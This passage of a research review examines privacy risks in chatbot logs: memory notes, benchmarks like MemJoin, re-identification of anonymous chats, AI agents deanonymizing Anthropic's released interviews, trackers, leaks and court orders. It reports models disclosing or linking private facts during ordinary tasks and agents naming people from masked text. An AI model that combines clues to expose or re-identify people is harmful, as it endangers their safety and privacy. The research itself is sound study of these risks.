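The model also labelled 52% of the notes as containing psychological content, and its labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time. The category is broad, and nearly three quarters of these notes recorded a "desire", which includes any preference or goal. Notes about emotions, such as one saying that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, made up about 7% of the whole sample. Dash and colleagues observe that ChatGPT tended to save lasting preferences and plans rather than passing moods, in line with OpenAI's policy. A regular evening class fits that policy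 better than one late night, but the researchers didn't count notes about routines separately.

The paper's best-known reassurance is that 84% of the notes are directly grounded in what the user wrote, but this figure is actually the average share of a note's words that also appear in the user's history. A long history contains most common words, so a note could score well without being true. The history also included ChatGPT's earlier notes, so if ChatGPT repeated a mistake, the earlier note could count as support for the later one. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

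A separate test is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history:

| Judgement | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on about 94% of a sample of 50 judgements. It rated some notes as unsupported only because the information came from an uploaded file it hadn't seen. Other notes went beyond the request. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else.

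In Garimella's audit, about 65% of individual notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Names appeared in 14.6%, jobs or finances in 5.8%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. More than a quarter of the users had notes with identifying details about someone else, such as a child's name and age or a spouse's employer. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and checked only some of the labels, so the smaller percentages are approximate. Both audits cover saved notes, but the summaries ChatGPT now writes may contain a different mix.

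### Three chats and an empty home

A dull note can still matter when someone combines it with others. In this invented example, one person has three short chats over two months:

| When | What the user writes | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | "I live on my own and forget to water things. Which houseplants will survive?" | Where they live and when they go out |
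| Late September | "My pottery class is on Thursdays from 7 to 9. What can I eat before I leave at 6:30?" | Where they live and whether anyone else is at home |
| October | "Write a note asking the courier to leave my parcel for 12 Elm Road at number 14." | Who lives there and when they go out |

Together, the chats suggest that 12 Elm Road is empty on Thursdays from 6:30 p.m. until some time after 9. A reader needs all three to work this out, because the first suggests that no partner is at home, the second gives the time, and the third gives the address. A filter that checked each message separately might flag the address, but probably not the houseplants or the pottery class.

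The account shows that the same person wrote all three messages, but the three facts may not all still be true. The class may have ended, or a friend may have moved in. If each fact has a 90% chance of still holding, and the chances are independent, there is only a 73% chance that all three do. Combining chats therefore makes a conclusion more specific but gives it more ways to be wrong. Further evidence, such as a question about pottery glazes in November, could raise the odds.

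ChatGPT's saved notes would rarely contain all of these details. Only 29 of the 12,112 notes in Garimella's audit included a postcode or street address. The full log is much more likely to contain an address, since people put addresses into letters, forms and delivery notes.

### Testing memory with scattered facts

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of combination with a benchmark called MemJoin. In each of its 288 synthetic cases, the facts linking a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date are spread over four or five conversations. In one case, the first conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. Later conversations connect the user's next payment to that name and give its date. The user then asks for an ordinary message about a changed payment date, which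 doesn't need to mention the arrears.

The researchers accepted a case only if three language models all judged that no single conversation established the link, and at least two of them recovered it from the full history.

Yang and colleagues then tried six memory systems that developers can build into chatbots: A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0, MemGPT, MemoryBank and SimpleMem. Each one read the conversations in order, stored its own notes and retrieved up to five for the final request. In the main test, the language model Qwen3.5-9B answered each request three times, with an instruction not to volunteer private facts the task didn't require. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three replies stated the person, service, place and date together.

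| What the model could read | Cases with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| No history | 0% |
| Up to five retrieved notes | 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the system |
| All stored notes | 6.6% to 17.7% |
| The full conversations | 22.9% |

The memory systems disclosed less than the full conversations did, partly because some of them failed to store or retrieve the necessary facts. A-Mem and MemGPT always passed on the service, the place and the date, but their disclosure rates were still just 13.9% and 11.1%. Disclosure also required the model to link the facts to the same person.

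To test this, the researchers changed the notes in 207 cases so that a name or code shared by several notes had a different label in each one. They left the service, place and date visible. MemGPT's disclosure rate fell from 15.0% to 1.9%, and A-Mem's fell from 16.4% to 7.7%, so disclosure depends on the connections between notes as well as their contents. However, the change also made replies to some tasks less helpful and refusals more common, so part of the drop may reflect generally worse performance.

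These percentages measure how often a chatbot reveals a connection while doing something else, such as writing a recipe. An analyst who asked directly, for example about when 12 Elm Road is empty, would probably find the connection much more often, because at least two of the three checking models had already recovered it in every case.

MemJoin also can't show how often real histories contain such combinations, because the researchers started with each secret and then scattered the clues. The study included no real users, had no systematic human check of the replies, and didn't test the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

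### How memory draws out more details

MemJoin holds what the user has said constant and measures what a chatbot does with it. A chatbot's memory can also change what the user says later. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users over 80 conversations each. Each user had 24 attributes, such as age, occupation, income, household type and number of vehicles, taken from a single respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models were used in turn as the chatbot.

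After each conversation, the chatbot's model wrote a summary. It did this in both conditions, but could read the earlier summaries during later conversations in only one. After every fifth conversation, the same model read all the summaries so far and tried to infer the 24 attributes. The score is the share it got right, with less weight for attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.

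| Model acting as the chatbot | Score without consulting memory | Score with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

These are the scores after all 80 conversations. Memory added five to eight percentage points, but the models recovered half or more of the attributes even without the summaries. Turning off personalisation while the provider keeps the log would therefore leave most of the information in place. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because some attributes have only two possible values and others have more than 200.

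Early on, memory sometimes lowered the score because users had less to repeat, so their conversations were shorter and the summaries contained less about them. Later, scores were higher with memory, and the gap generally widened. Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. In their example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the summary includes it. In a later conversation, the chatbot assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a new detail, which goes into the next summary.

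Several comparisons support this explanation. In the first conversation, when the chatbot had nothing to remember yet, users revealed attribute values at almost the same rate with and without memory. In later conversations, the rates for users' opening messages still barely differed. The gap appeared only after the chatbot had replied, when 18.5% of users' subsequent messages revealed a value with memory, compared with 12.1% without it.

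The researchers also removed every mention of some randomly chosen attributes from the chatbot's replies over ten conversations. Users then disclosed 37 of every 1,000 such attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 that the researchers left alone. The reduction was more than twice what the researchers had predicted from the effect of a single reply, which suggests that each mention made later ones more likely.

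Users couldn't easily stop the model from guessing their attributes. Correcting a wrong guess meant stating the right answer. In a version where users avoided stating their attributes, refusing to discuss health insurance pushed the model's next guess towards "not covered", which exposed people without insurance and misrepresented those who had it.

A simulation can show that such a loop is possible, but not how strong it is in ordinary use. Each simulated user had a profile, and Liu and colleagues found that simulated users in general volunteer more about their lives than real ones do. The pattern did hold when a different model simulated the users. But the researchers removed any request that would change a fixed attribute, such as one about moving house, so nothing in these lives went out of date. They also left out working hours and commuting time, because those apply only to some people,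 so the scores reveal little about daily routines.

A small pilot with real people also suggests that memory helps a chatbot infer personal attributes. Eight participants each had 30 conversations about their own lives, with memory switching on or off after every five. The researchers told them not to state eight attributes, including age, occupation and marital status. By the end, the model had correctly inferred between three and six of the eight for each person. It made 31 of the first correct guesses with memory on and seven with it off, and every participant had more with memory on. Seven participants had at least one correctly inferred attribute that they didn't recall stating. Some correct guesses may have been luck, since the test had only two options for sex, but luck wouldn't explain why so many came with memory on.

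### How people judged conclusions about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users what a program could infer about them from their own chat histories. The participants were aged 18 to 54 and lived in the United States, and most used chatbots every day. Each uploaded an export of their history, and the program selected up to 100 recent conversations and at most four of the user's messages from each.

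GPT-4.1 Mini first extracted facts, each linked to its source message. GPT-5.1 then combined new facts with related ones from earlier conversations and proposed inferences that went beyond them. On average, each person's 208 messages produced 554 facts and 411 inferences, or about two inferences per message.

The program sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, personality, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals. Behavioural patterns covers routines, habits and lifestyle, so it is the closest to what an analyst would want to know about someone's week. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the program added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. One participant had only a single inference about relationships, so the total was 215 rather than 216. Thirty-six of these were behavioural patterns.

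Participants rated only 3% of the 7,395 inferences that the program made, and they had picked half of those themselves. They rated 77.2% as accurate (4 or 5 out of 5), 7.0% as neutral (3), and the rest, about one in six, as wrong. The 77.2% covers all six categories, but it isn't an estimate for all 7,395 inferences because the sample was small and partly self-selected. The researchers also didn't have participants unknowingly rate inferences from a stranger's history, which would have provided a baseline for how many were vague enough to fit almost anyone.

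Some of the mistakes show how a program can infer a routine that doesn't exist. One participant objected, "I only asked you one time", after the program treated a single request as a lasting pattern. Another had pasted in a job advertisement, and the program treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In other cases, it used messages from someone else who shared the account. More conversations would not necessarily correct such errors, because a second pasted advertisement could seem to confirm the first.

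On five-point scales, participants rated their interest at 4.33 on average, compared with 1.67 for feeling upset and 1.72 for feeling afraid. Several treated the inferences as a way to learn about themselves, and one said it was "almost like a journal". Participants were more comfortable with inferences they considered useful for the system to know. They may have been less worried because the researchers saw an inference only if the participant chose to share it. People who dislike the idea of a program reading their chats were also less likely to volunteer.

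Some participants reacted strongly despite the averages, and 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort score of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for the least intrusive and least surprising ones. One participant didn't dispute the program's conclusion that she might be socially isolated, but she was startled that her earlier conversations had revealed it.

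Participants' comfort also depended on who would use an inference and for what:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose relevant advertisements | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

Participants had chosen to use ChatGPT and got something in return, such as help with emails, but they had no such arrangement with advertisers. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems or trouble managing time. Participants were more protective of inferences about their relationships than of those about their interests, even when the platform was the one receiving them.

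The survey always described the platform as using data to improve conversations and advertisers as using it for advertising, so its results can't separate distrust of advertisers from dislike of targeted advertisements. In practice, a platform can also use conversations for advertising. OpenAI, for example, has introduced advertisements that it personalises using the conversation.

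## Linking an anonymous conversation to a person

The three chats about houseplants, a pottery class and a parcel suggest that the writer's home is empty on Thursday evenings. Without the address, a burglar couldn't use this, because the home could be any of thousands. But if the burglar works out who wrote the chats, the address may be easy to find in a directory or a property register, and the burglar would then know which home is likely to be empty on Thursday evenings.

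Once a reader knows whose log it is, everything else in it also becomes part of that person's biography. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* about the search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006, which included searches about illness, lawsuits, debts and family crises.

Re-identification can mean three different tasks:

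| Task | What the analyst needs | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a chat to a known account | Earlier chats from known accounts | The account that probably sent it |
| Grouping chats by author | Only the anonymous chats | Sets of chats that probably share an author, but no name |
| Finding a real-world identity | The anonymous text and public information, such as web pages | A name |

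Chatbot providers can best match chats to accounts because they hold the earlier chats. Anyone with the text and a web connection can try to identify the writer.

### Matching a chat to a known account

Some people use chatbots through a proxy, a service that passes on their messages without their name, internet address or other metadata. The chatbot provider still sees the text, and if the person once used a named account, it could compare the new messages with the old ones.

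Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, tested how often this would work on two public collections, WildChat and SWE-Chat. SWE-Chat contains programmers' conversations with coding agents, which are chatbots that write and change software. After cleaning, WildChat had 172,509 conversations from 25,357 users, about 7 each, and SWE-Chat had 3,989 from 146 users, about 27 each.

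The researchers put each collection in date order and treated its latest quarter as anonymous. An embedding model turned every conversation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar conversations. In the simplest version of the test, the program found the closest earlier conversation and named its author, unless that conversation was too different. Some people in the latest quarter had no earlier conversations, so the correct result for these outsiders was no match. The results below use a cut-off at which the program wrongly matched 10% of the outsiders to an earlier author.

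At that setting, the program correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of about 30 known SWE-Chat users, depending on the matching method. For WildChat, which had 500 to 1,500 known users depending on the period, the figure was at most about 10%. Random guessing stayed below 5% for SWE-Chat and reached 1% at most for WildChat. In one example, the program linked two WildChat conversations that the same user had written five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates. (Rewriting the messages to disguise their authors barely changed the rates.)

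The SWE-Chat figure is imprecise because it is based on so few people. If the program matched 15 out of 30, the true rate could be between about a third and two thirds.

The "at least one" measure also makes the program look better for people who chat a lot. If the program has a 5% chance of matching any single chat, and the chances are independent, its chance of matching at least one grows quickly:

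| Anonymous chats from one user | Chance of at least one correct match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

The user with 20 chats would count as re-identified if the program matched one chat correctly, even if it matched the other 19 to strangers or to nobody. This is a sensible measure for someone who wants none of their chats traced, but it doesn't show how much of their routine an analyst would recover. Pham and colleagues apply the same rule to outsiders, who count as wrongly accepted after a single mistake. Heavy users among the outsiders therefore force a stricter cut-off, which offsets some of the advantage.

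How often the program wrongly matches people without a known account matters as much as how often it correctly matches people with one. Suppose 1,000 anonymous users have a known account and 1,000 don't. On the WildChat figures, the program would correctly match a chat for up to 100 of the first group and wrongly accept about 100 of the second. At most about half of the people it accepted would be matched correctly, and probably fewer, since it would also match some known users to the wrong account. If only one anonymous user in ten had a known account, the limit would be about a tenth. For the coding agents, the limits are 83 to 88% when half the users have a known account and 36 to 45% when one in ten does.

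*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) reports a much higher success rate for WildChat. The researchers took the opening messages of 20 conversations from each of 1,034 active users and trained programs on most of them. The best program correctly named the author of a new message 64% of the time, but it was choosing among about 828 known users, and the author was always one of them. When the researchers added outsiders and set the cut-off to accept 1% of them, the program accepted only about 16% of the known users' messages.

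Even the 64% may partly reflect repeated text. A simple program that counted words and word pairs scored 63%, and it would easily recognise a template that someone sent repeatedly. Hicke and Tomlinson found many such templates in WildChat. Pham and colleagues deleted exact duplicates and most near-duplicates, but Patel and colleagues don't mention doing this.

Their experiments help explain why coding chats were easier to match. With all 1,034 users, the word-counting method was right 39% of the time when it had 5 messages from each user to learn from, and 62% when it had 20. With only 100 users and 20 messages each, it reached 77%. SWE-Chat had both more conversations per person and far fewer people to tell apart.

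Programmers also tend to return to the same project. Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses and project names, but a conversation about unusual software could still resemble an earlier one about it. Where a project had only one user and no username, they treated the project as the user's identity. In some matches, the program may therefore have recognised the software rather than the person.

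The labels are less reliable in WildChat, where Pham and colleagues had to define a user by a coded internet address and two browser details. Someone who switched from a laptop to a phone counted as two users, which made correct matches harder. Older data also gave worse results in both collections, presumably because people's topics and habits change. Adding more past conversations didn't always help, because it also added more candidates.

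### Grouping chats by an unknown author

An analyst without account names can still try to group anonymous chats by author. One group might include chats about a pottery class, houseplants and a parcel. If any chat in the group reveals the author's name, the analyst can link that name to all of them.

Pham and colleagues tested this on the same two collections, using a score called BCubed F. For each chat, they calculated the share of chats in its pile that the same person wrote, and the share of that person's chats that ended up in the pile. They then averaged each share over all chats and combined the two averages in the same way as F1.

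The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as putting every chat in its own pile. Suppose a woman wrote ten chats, and the program puts five of them in a pile with five chats by other people. That pile contains half of her chats, and half of the chats in it are hers, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.5.

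A set of conversations that may come from several people is a poor basis for reconstructing one person's week. It might combine one person's Tuesday class with another's night shifts and a third's address, and an analyst could not tell from the set which details belonged to whom. It could still give an investigator useful leads to check by hand.

Pham and colleagues also assumed that the proxy hides or blurs the time of each message. In that case, even an analyst who correctly grouped all of one person's conversations would learn only about the routines that person had mentioned, and couldn't use message times to estimate when they slept.

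### Finding a name from public information

Sometimes a chat is easy to trace because its output is published. *Developing Story* (2024) describes WildChat conversations in which journalists had the chatbot write articles. The conversations had no account names, but the researchers traced them to two news agencies, one in southern California and one covering a small Mediterranean country, by finding closely similar articles on the agencies' websites.

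Most chats don't end in a published article, so the analyst has to combine smaller clues. Ko and colleagues tested whether an AI agent (a language model that can search the web by itself) could do this with ordinary ChatGPT logs. They had GPT-5 select 30 conversations relevant to privacy from 1,916 sessions, leaving out those that were mostly debugging or grammar correction. They replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. A Gemini agent then read all 30 conversations together and tried to identify the people behind them.

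The agent correctly identified one person. It used a rough location and an affiliation to find a broad group of candidates, then used the person's role and research topic to narrow the group to a particular field or team. Clues about publications narrowed it further to a few people, and the agent chose among them by comparing events in the chats with public career histories. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users.

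None of the available denominators gives a valid rate of identification. One in 30 isn't the risk per conversation, because the agent combined clues from several conversations and GPT-5 had picked the 30 for their content. One in 1,916 would count every session as a separate person whom the agent had tried to identify. One in 12 may be closest, but nobody knows how many of the 12 people wrote the 30 conversations. The identified person also had a public record of publications, which most ChatGPT users don't have. The case shows that an agent can put a name to masked chat logs, though most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of people.

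The same researchers removed old AOL search histories in which people had searched for their own names, then gave an agent 40 of the remaining histories, chosen because each repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent proposed ten identities that the researchers could support with public evidence. As before, this rate applies only to histories chosen for their clues.

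Ko and colleagues argue that conversations can reveal more than searches because the chatbot asks questions. A search for "knee pain" reveals little about the person. If a chatbot asks how the user got injured, the user may also say when and where it happened, and during which sport.

A routine can help identify someone. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues created pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, with ten people in each and only one person in both. In 20 of the pairs, the shared clues concerned times and places, such as when someone started work or entered a restricted area. When asked to find the person in both tables, GPT-5 succeeded in 18 cases and Claude 4.5 in 17. When asked for an ordinary analysis that required no names, Claude still made the link in 14 cases and GPT-5 in 5. A random guess would be right one time in 100, but matching people between tables of ten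 is easier than finding someone in a city, where thousands of people start work at 8:30.

### Anthropic's published interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. An AI system had interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The interviews aren't typical chatbot logs. The AI asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result, which is almost asking for the contents of a published paper.

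In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work. An agent then searched for the publications, which took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents per interview. The agent reported very high confidence in its matches for seven interviews, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which point to one person because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group.

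Other researchers then searched the same interviews. Ko and colleagues also reported confirming the identities of six scientists, but they couldn't tell whether these were the same people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct.

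Two studies went through all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) kept 53 in which verifiable evidence pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) counted 43, and in nearly all of these an agent had named the same person in at least three of four runs.

| Study | Interviews considered | Matches | Share |
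|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 125 scientists, of whom 24 discussed published work | 6 | 4.8% of 125; 25% of 24 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 125 scientists, of whom 33 discussed past research | 9 | 7.2% of 125; 27% of 33 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |
| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% |

The published interviews include no names to check against, so all of these counts depend on judgement. Li's comparison of interviews with specific publications is fairly strong evidence. Repeated runs are weaker evidence, because an agent can make the same mistake three times. An interview that produced no match in 2026 could still become identifiable later, since Li notes that some scientists described papers that hadn't come out yet.

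A match can attach a participant's name to remarks they might not want their colleagues to read. Some participants had criticised collaborators or admitted doubts about their technical skills. The interviewer had assured people in the general workforce that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous.

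### Synthetic interviews with known answers

To build a test with known answers, Wen and Li found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and collected facts from the web pages these people had linked to. A language model then invented an interview with each person about AI at work, without stating their name. Human readers couldn't distinguish these interviews from Anthropic's real ones, judging correctly 49% of the time.

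The five best agents gave the correct name for 47 to 48% of the interviews. This measures success much better than a handful of confirmed cases, because it counts failures too. But it applies to people who had advertised themselves online and whose web pages supplied the facts for the interviews. The model was also told to include as many of those facts as possible. Wen and Li warn against reading the result as a rate for the general population. Their own rate for the real interviews was 3.4%, which shows how large the difference could be.

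The scoring is also lenient. An agent could propose several names, and the answer counted as correct if any of them matched. The matching rule allowed for spelling mistakes, but it would also treat "John Smith" and "John Stone" as the same person. Such false matches are probably rare, so they may not have changed the results much.

The longer lists of names would be less of a problem in practice, because the agents also stated how confident they were, and an analyst could ignore the names given with less confidence. For six of the agents, only 18 to 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence. With real interviews or chat logs, that confidence might be less reliable, since the right person may have no web page.

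The agents' success depended heavily on a person's public record. Counting only high-confidence answers, they identified on average 51% of professors but 6% of actors. Professors were easier to identify because a university, a research subject and a list of papers often fit only one person, while a large cast shares a film credit. The main difficulty was finding a page that named the right person. Once that name appeared in a search result, the agents chose it 91% of the time.

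Three models named 15 to 28% of the people even without web access, presumably because they had learned about those people in training. A private individual with an ordinary job and little online presence would be harder to identify, with or without a web search.

### How more text changes the odds

A longer log gives an analyst more clues to compare. Lermen and colleagues measured this effect with 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films. They split each user's posts into two profiles, one from a large film forum and one from several smaller ones. A program then tried to match the two profiles using only the films and opinions mentioned. They set the program's cut-off so that 90% of the matches it reported were correct.

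| Films mentioned in both profiles | Users | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

One shared film was almost useless for identifying someone, since many people discuss the same popular films. Ten or more made a combination that few other users had. Unremarkable facts in a chat log, such as a town, a type of job, a Thursday class and a child's age, can together narrow down who wrote it in the same way.

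These percentages don't apply to chatbots, because film fans write opinions for others to read, and every user in the test had a second profile to find.

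## Who obtains the logs, what harm can follow and what the law covers

A recipient needs to re-identify a person only if the log has no name on it, and many recipients also get the name or an email address that works just as well. The provider has the user's account, and its staff may read parts of the conversations. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis reports on a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which found that every provider reserved the ability to have people review consumers' conversations, for example to check safety or quality. Some users publish their own chats, like those whose share links Mollaeefar and colleagues collected. Logs also reach others through trackers, breaches, legal orders and advertising, and the recipients learn very different amounts about a person's life.

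### Trackers on chatbot websites

A tracker is code from another company, such as Google or Meta, that a website's owner adds to measure visits or advertising. On a shop's website, it might report that a visitor opened a page titled "Men's Running Shoes". Chatbots usually give each conversation its own page, with a title based on the user's message. If someone asks what to eat before a Thursday pottery class, the title might be "Dinner before pottery class", and the same code would send that title to the tracking company.

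Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, checked how often this happens. In May 2026 they opened free accounts on 25 general chatbots and 17 that specialise in education, health or law. They asked each one prepared questions, such as where to find a dentist in a certain neighbourhood, and moved between the conversations. They then searched the browser's outgoing traffic for the questions and titles. Of the 42 chatbot sites, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine of these also sent the user's question word for word. (They count iAsk twice, once for its educational chatbot and once for its emotional companion.)

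Nineteen of the 21 also sent the user's email address to a tracking company, sometimes hashed into a code. Hashing gives little protection against a company that already knows the address, because it can calculate the same code and look for a match. What matters more is whether one company received both the address and the conversation:

| What the tracking companies received | Chatbot sites |
|---|---|
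| One company got both in the same request | 3 |
| One company got both, linked by a shared identifier such as a cookie | 5 |
| One company got both, with no shared identifier visible | 7 |
| Different companies got the address and the conversation | 4 |
| Trackers got the conversation but no address | 2 |

In the third case, the company might still be able to link the two through the user's internet address or browser settings.

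The tracking company also learns from each request when the user was active, so over several weeks it could collect a list of topics and times. The list would be a poor substitute for the full log, partly because reopening an old conversation sent its title to a tracker on all nine sites that the researchers examined more closely. "Dinner before pottery class" could therefore appear on a Sunday just because the user wanted to find the recipe again.

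The audit used invented questions. The researchers accepted all cookies and connected only from the eastern United States, so the results may differ for users elsewhere or for those who refuse cookies. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers that received conversation titles, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it. If nothing else has changed, 18 of the 21 sites still send titles.

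The number of sites that send users' words could also be higher than nine. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 chatbots with the question "pregnancy test near me". Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent both the question and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a website's owner replay a visit. Bekos and colleagues found only titles leaving Genspark and ChatOn, and don't list SeaArt among the sites that leaked anything. The sites may have changed between the two tests. Jazlan and colleagues also unpacked compressed data before searching it, which could have revealed text that a simpler search would miss.

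*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study led by the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, also covered phone apps. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined the websites of nine services and the Android apps of eight. Six of the websites and three of the apps passed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. This definition of sharing is broader than the one behind the 21 of 42, so the two rates aren't comparable.

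A link can expose a conversation if anyone who has the link can open the page. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), an account of an earlier study of four services, reports that Grok and Perplexity sent such links to trackers, including Meta's. A tracking company could then have read the whole conversation, but ndurner's *LeakyLM* quotes the researchers as saying they had no evidence yet that trackers had done so. The audits therefore document that companies received conversation data, but not that they used it to infer anyone's weekly routine.

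### Leaks and breaches

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to chatbots from several companies, had left 17.6 million files in online storage that anyone could open (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, with prompts, replies and timestamps. Some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and the investigators found no evidence that criminals had copied them.

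Logs like these contain the message times needed to estimate someone's sleep, and a few also included an address. But the report doesn't give the number of logs per user, and a single chat isn't enough to infer a person's routine. Some of the logs came from businesses, including a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, and could embarrass a customer even without revealing their sleep times.

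Another leak exposed complete histories from Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects people to other companies' language models. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users’ Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. That is about 12 messages per user, too few to reveal most people's routines, but some users may have sent many more, enough to reveal theirs.

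The researcher told the app's maker, Codeway, about the problem on January 20, 2026. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, the company reportedly fixed it within hours, but the database may have been open for a long time before that. The researcher found the same flaw in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested.

Leaked conversations may come from people who never knowingly used a chatbot company's service. Bondu, which makes a talking toy, exposed over 50,000 children's chat logs to anyone with a Gmail account, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). A child who talks to a toy about school and bedtime also reveals something about the parents' evenings. In November 2026, a security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs language models for other companies, exposed some chats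 from the AI assistant in the note-taking app Notion, according to Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026).

There is better evidence that strangers use what they find when it has an obvious value. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and bait login credentials. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in the newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials, but doesn't say how often. The method also works only for secrets that trigger an alert when someone tries them, so it can't detect a stranger reading that a user's home is empty on Thursdays.

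### Courts and police

The largest known transfer of chatbot logs to outsiders comes from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other news organisations want to find out how ChatGPT uses and reproduces their articles. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million ChatGPT logs without users' names, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

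OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the news organisations and hand over only those, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI also argued that the full sample would compromise users' confidentiality even without names. Wang considered the existing safeguards adequate, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. The safeguards included a protective order, which restricts how the parties can use the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to hand over the full sample on January 5, 2026.

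In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Earlier in the case, from May to September 2025, she had made OpenAI keep conversations that users deleted.

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample of 20 million contains at most about one in 500 of them. If the sample is random, someone with 162 conversations, the average among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors, had at most about a one in four chance that any of them were included. A lawyer could therefore come across a stranger's confession in the sample, but would hardly ever find enough of that person's conversations to reconstruct their week.

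Police are more likely to want one person's full history. The FBI had already identified a suspect when it served a warrant on xAI, Grok's developer, to obtain that person's prompts, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2026).

Investigators can also start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. Stanford CIS (2025) describes what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts and replies. The government then asked OpenAI for information about the user who entered those prompts. The prompts appeared unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, but their wording could still lead to an account. Officers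 have since arrested a suspect, though the arrest alone doesn't show that OpenAI's records identified him.

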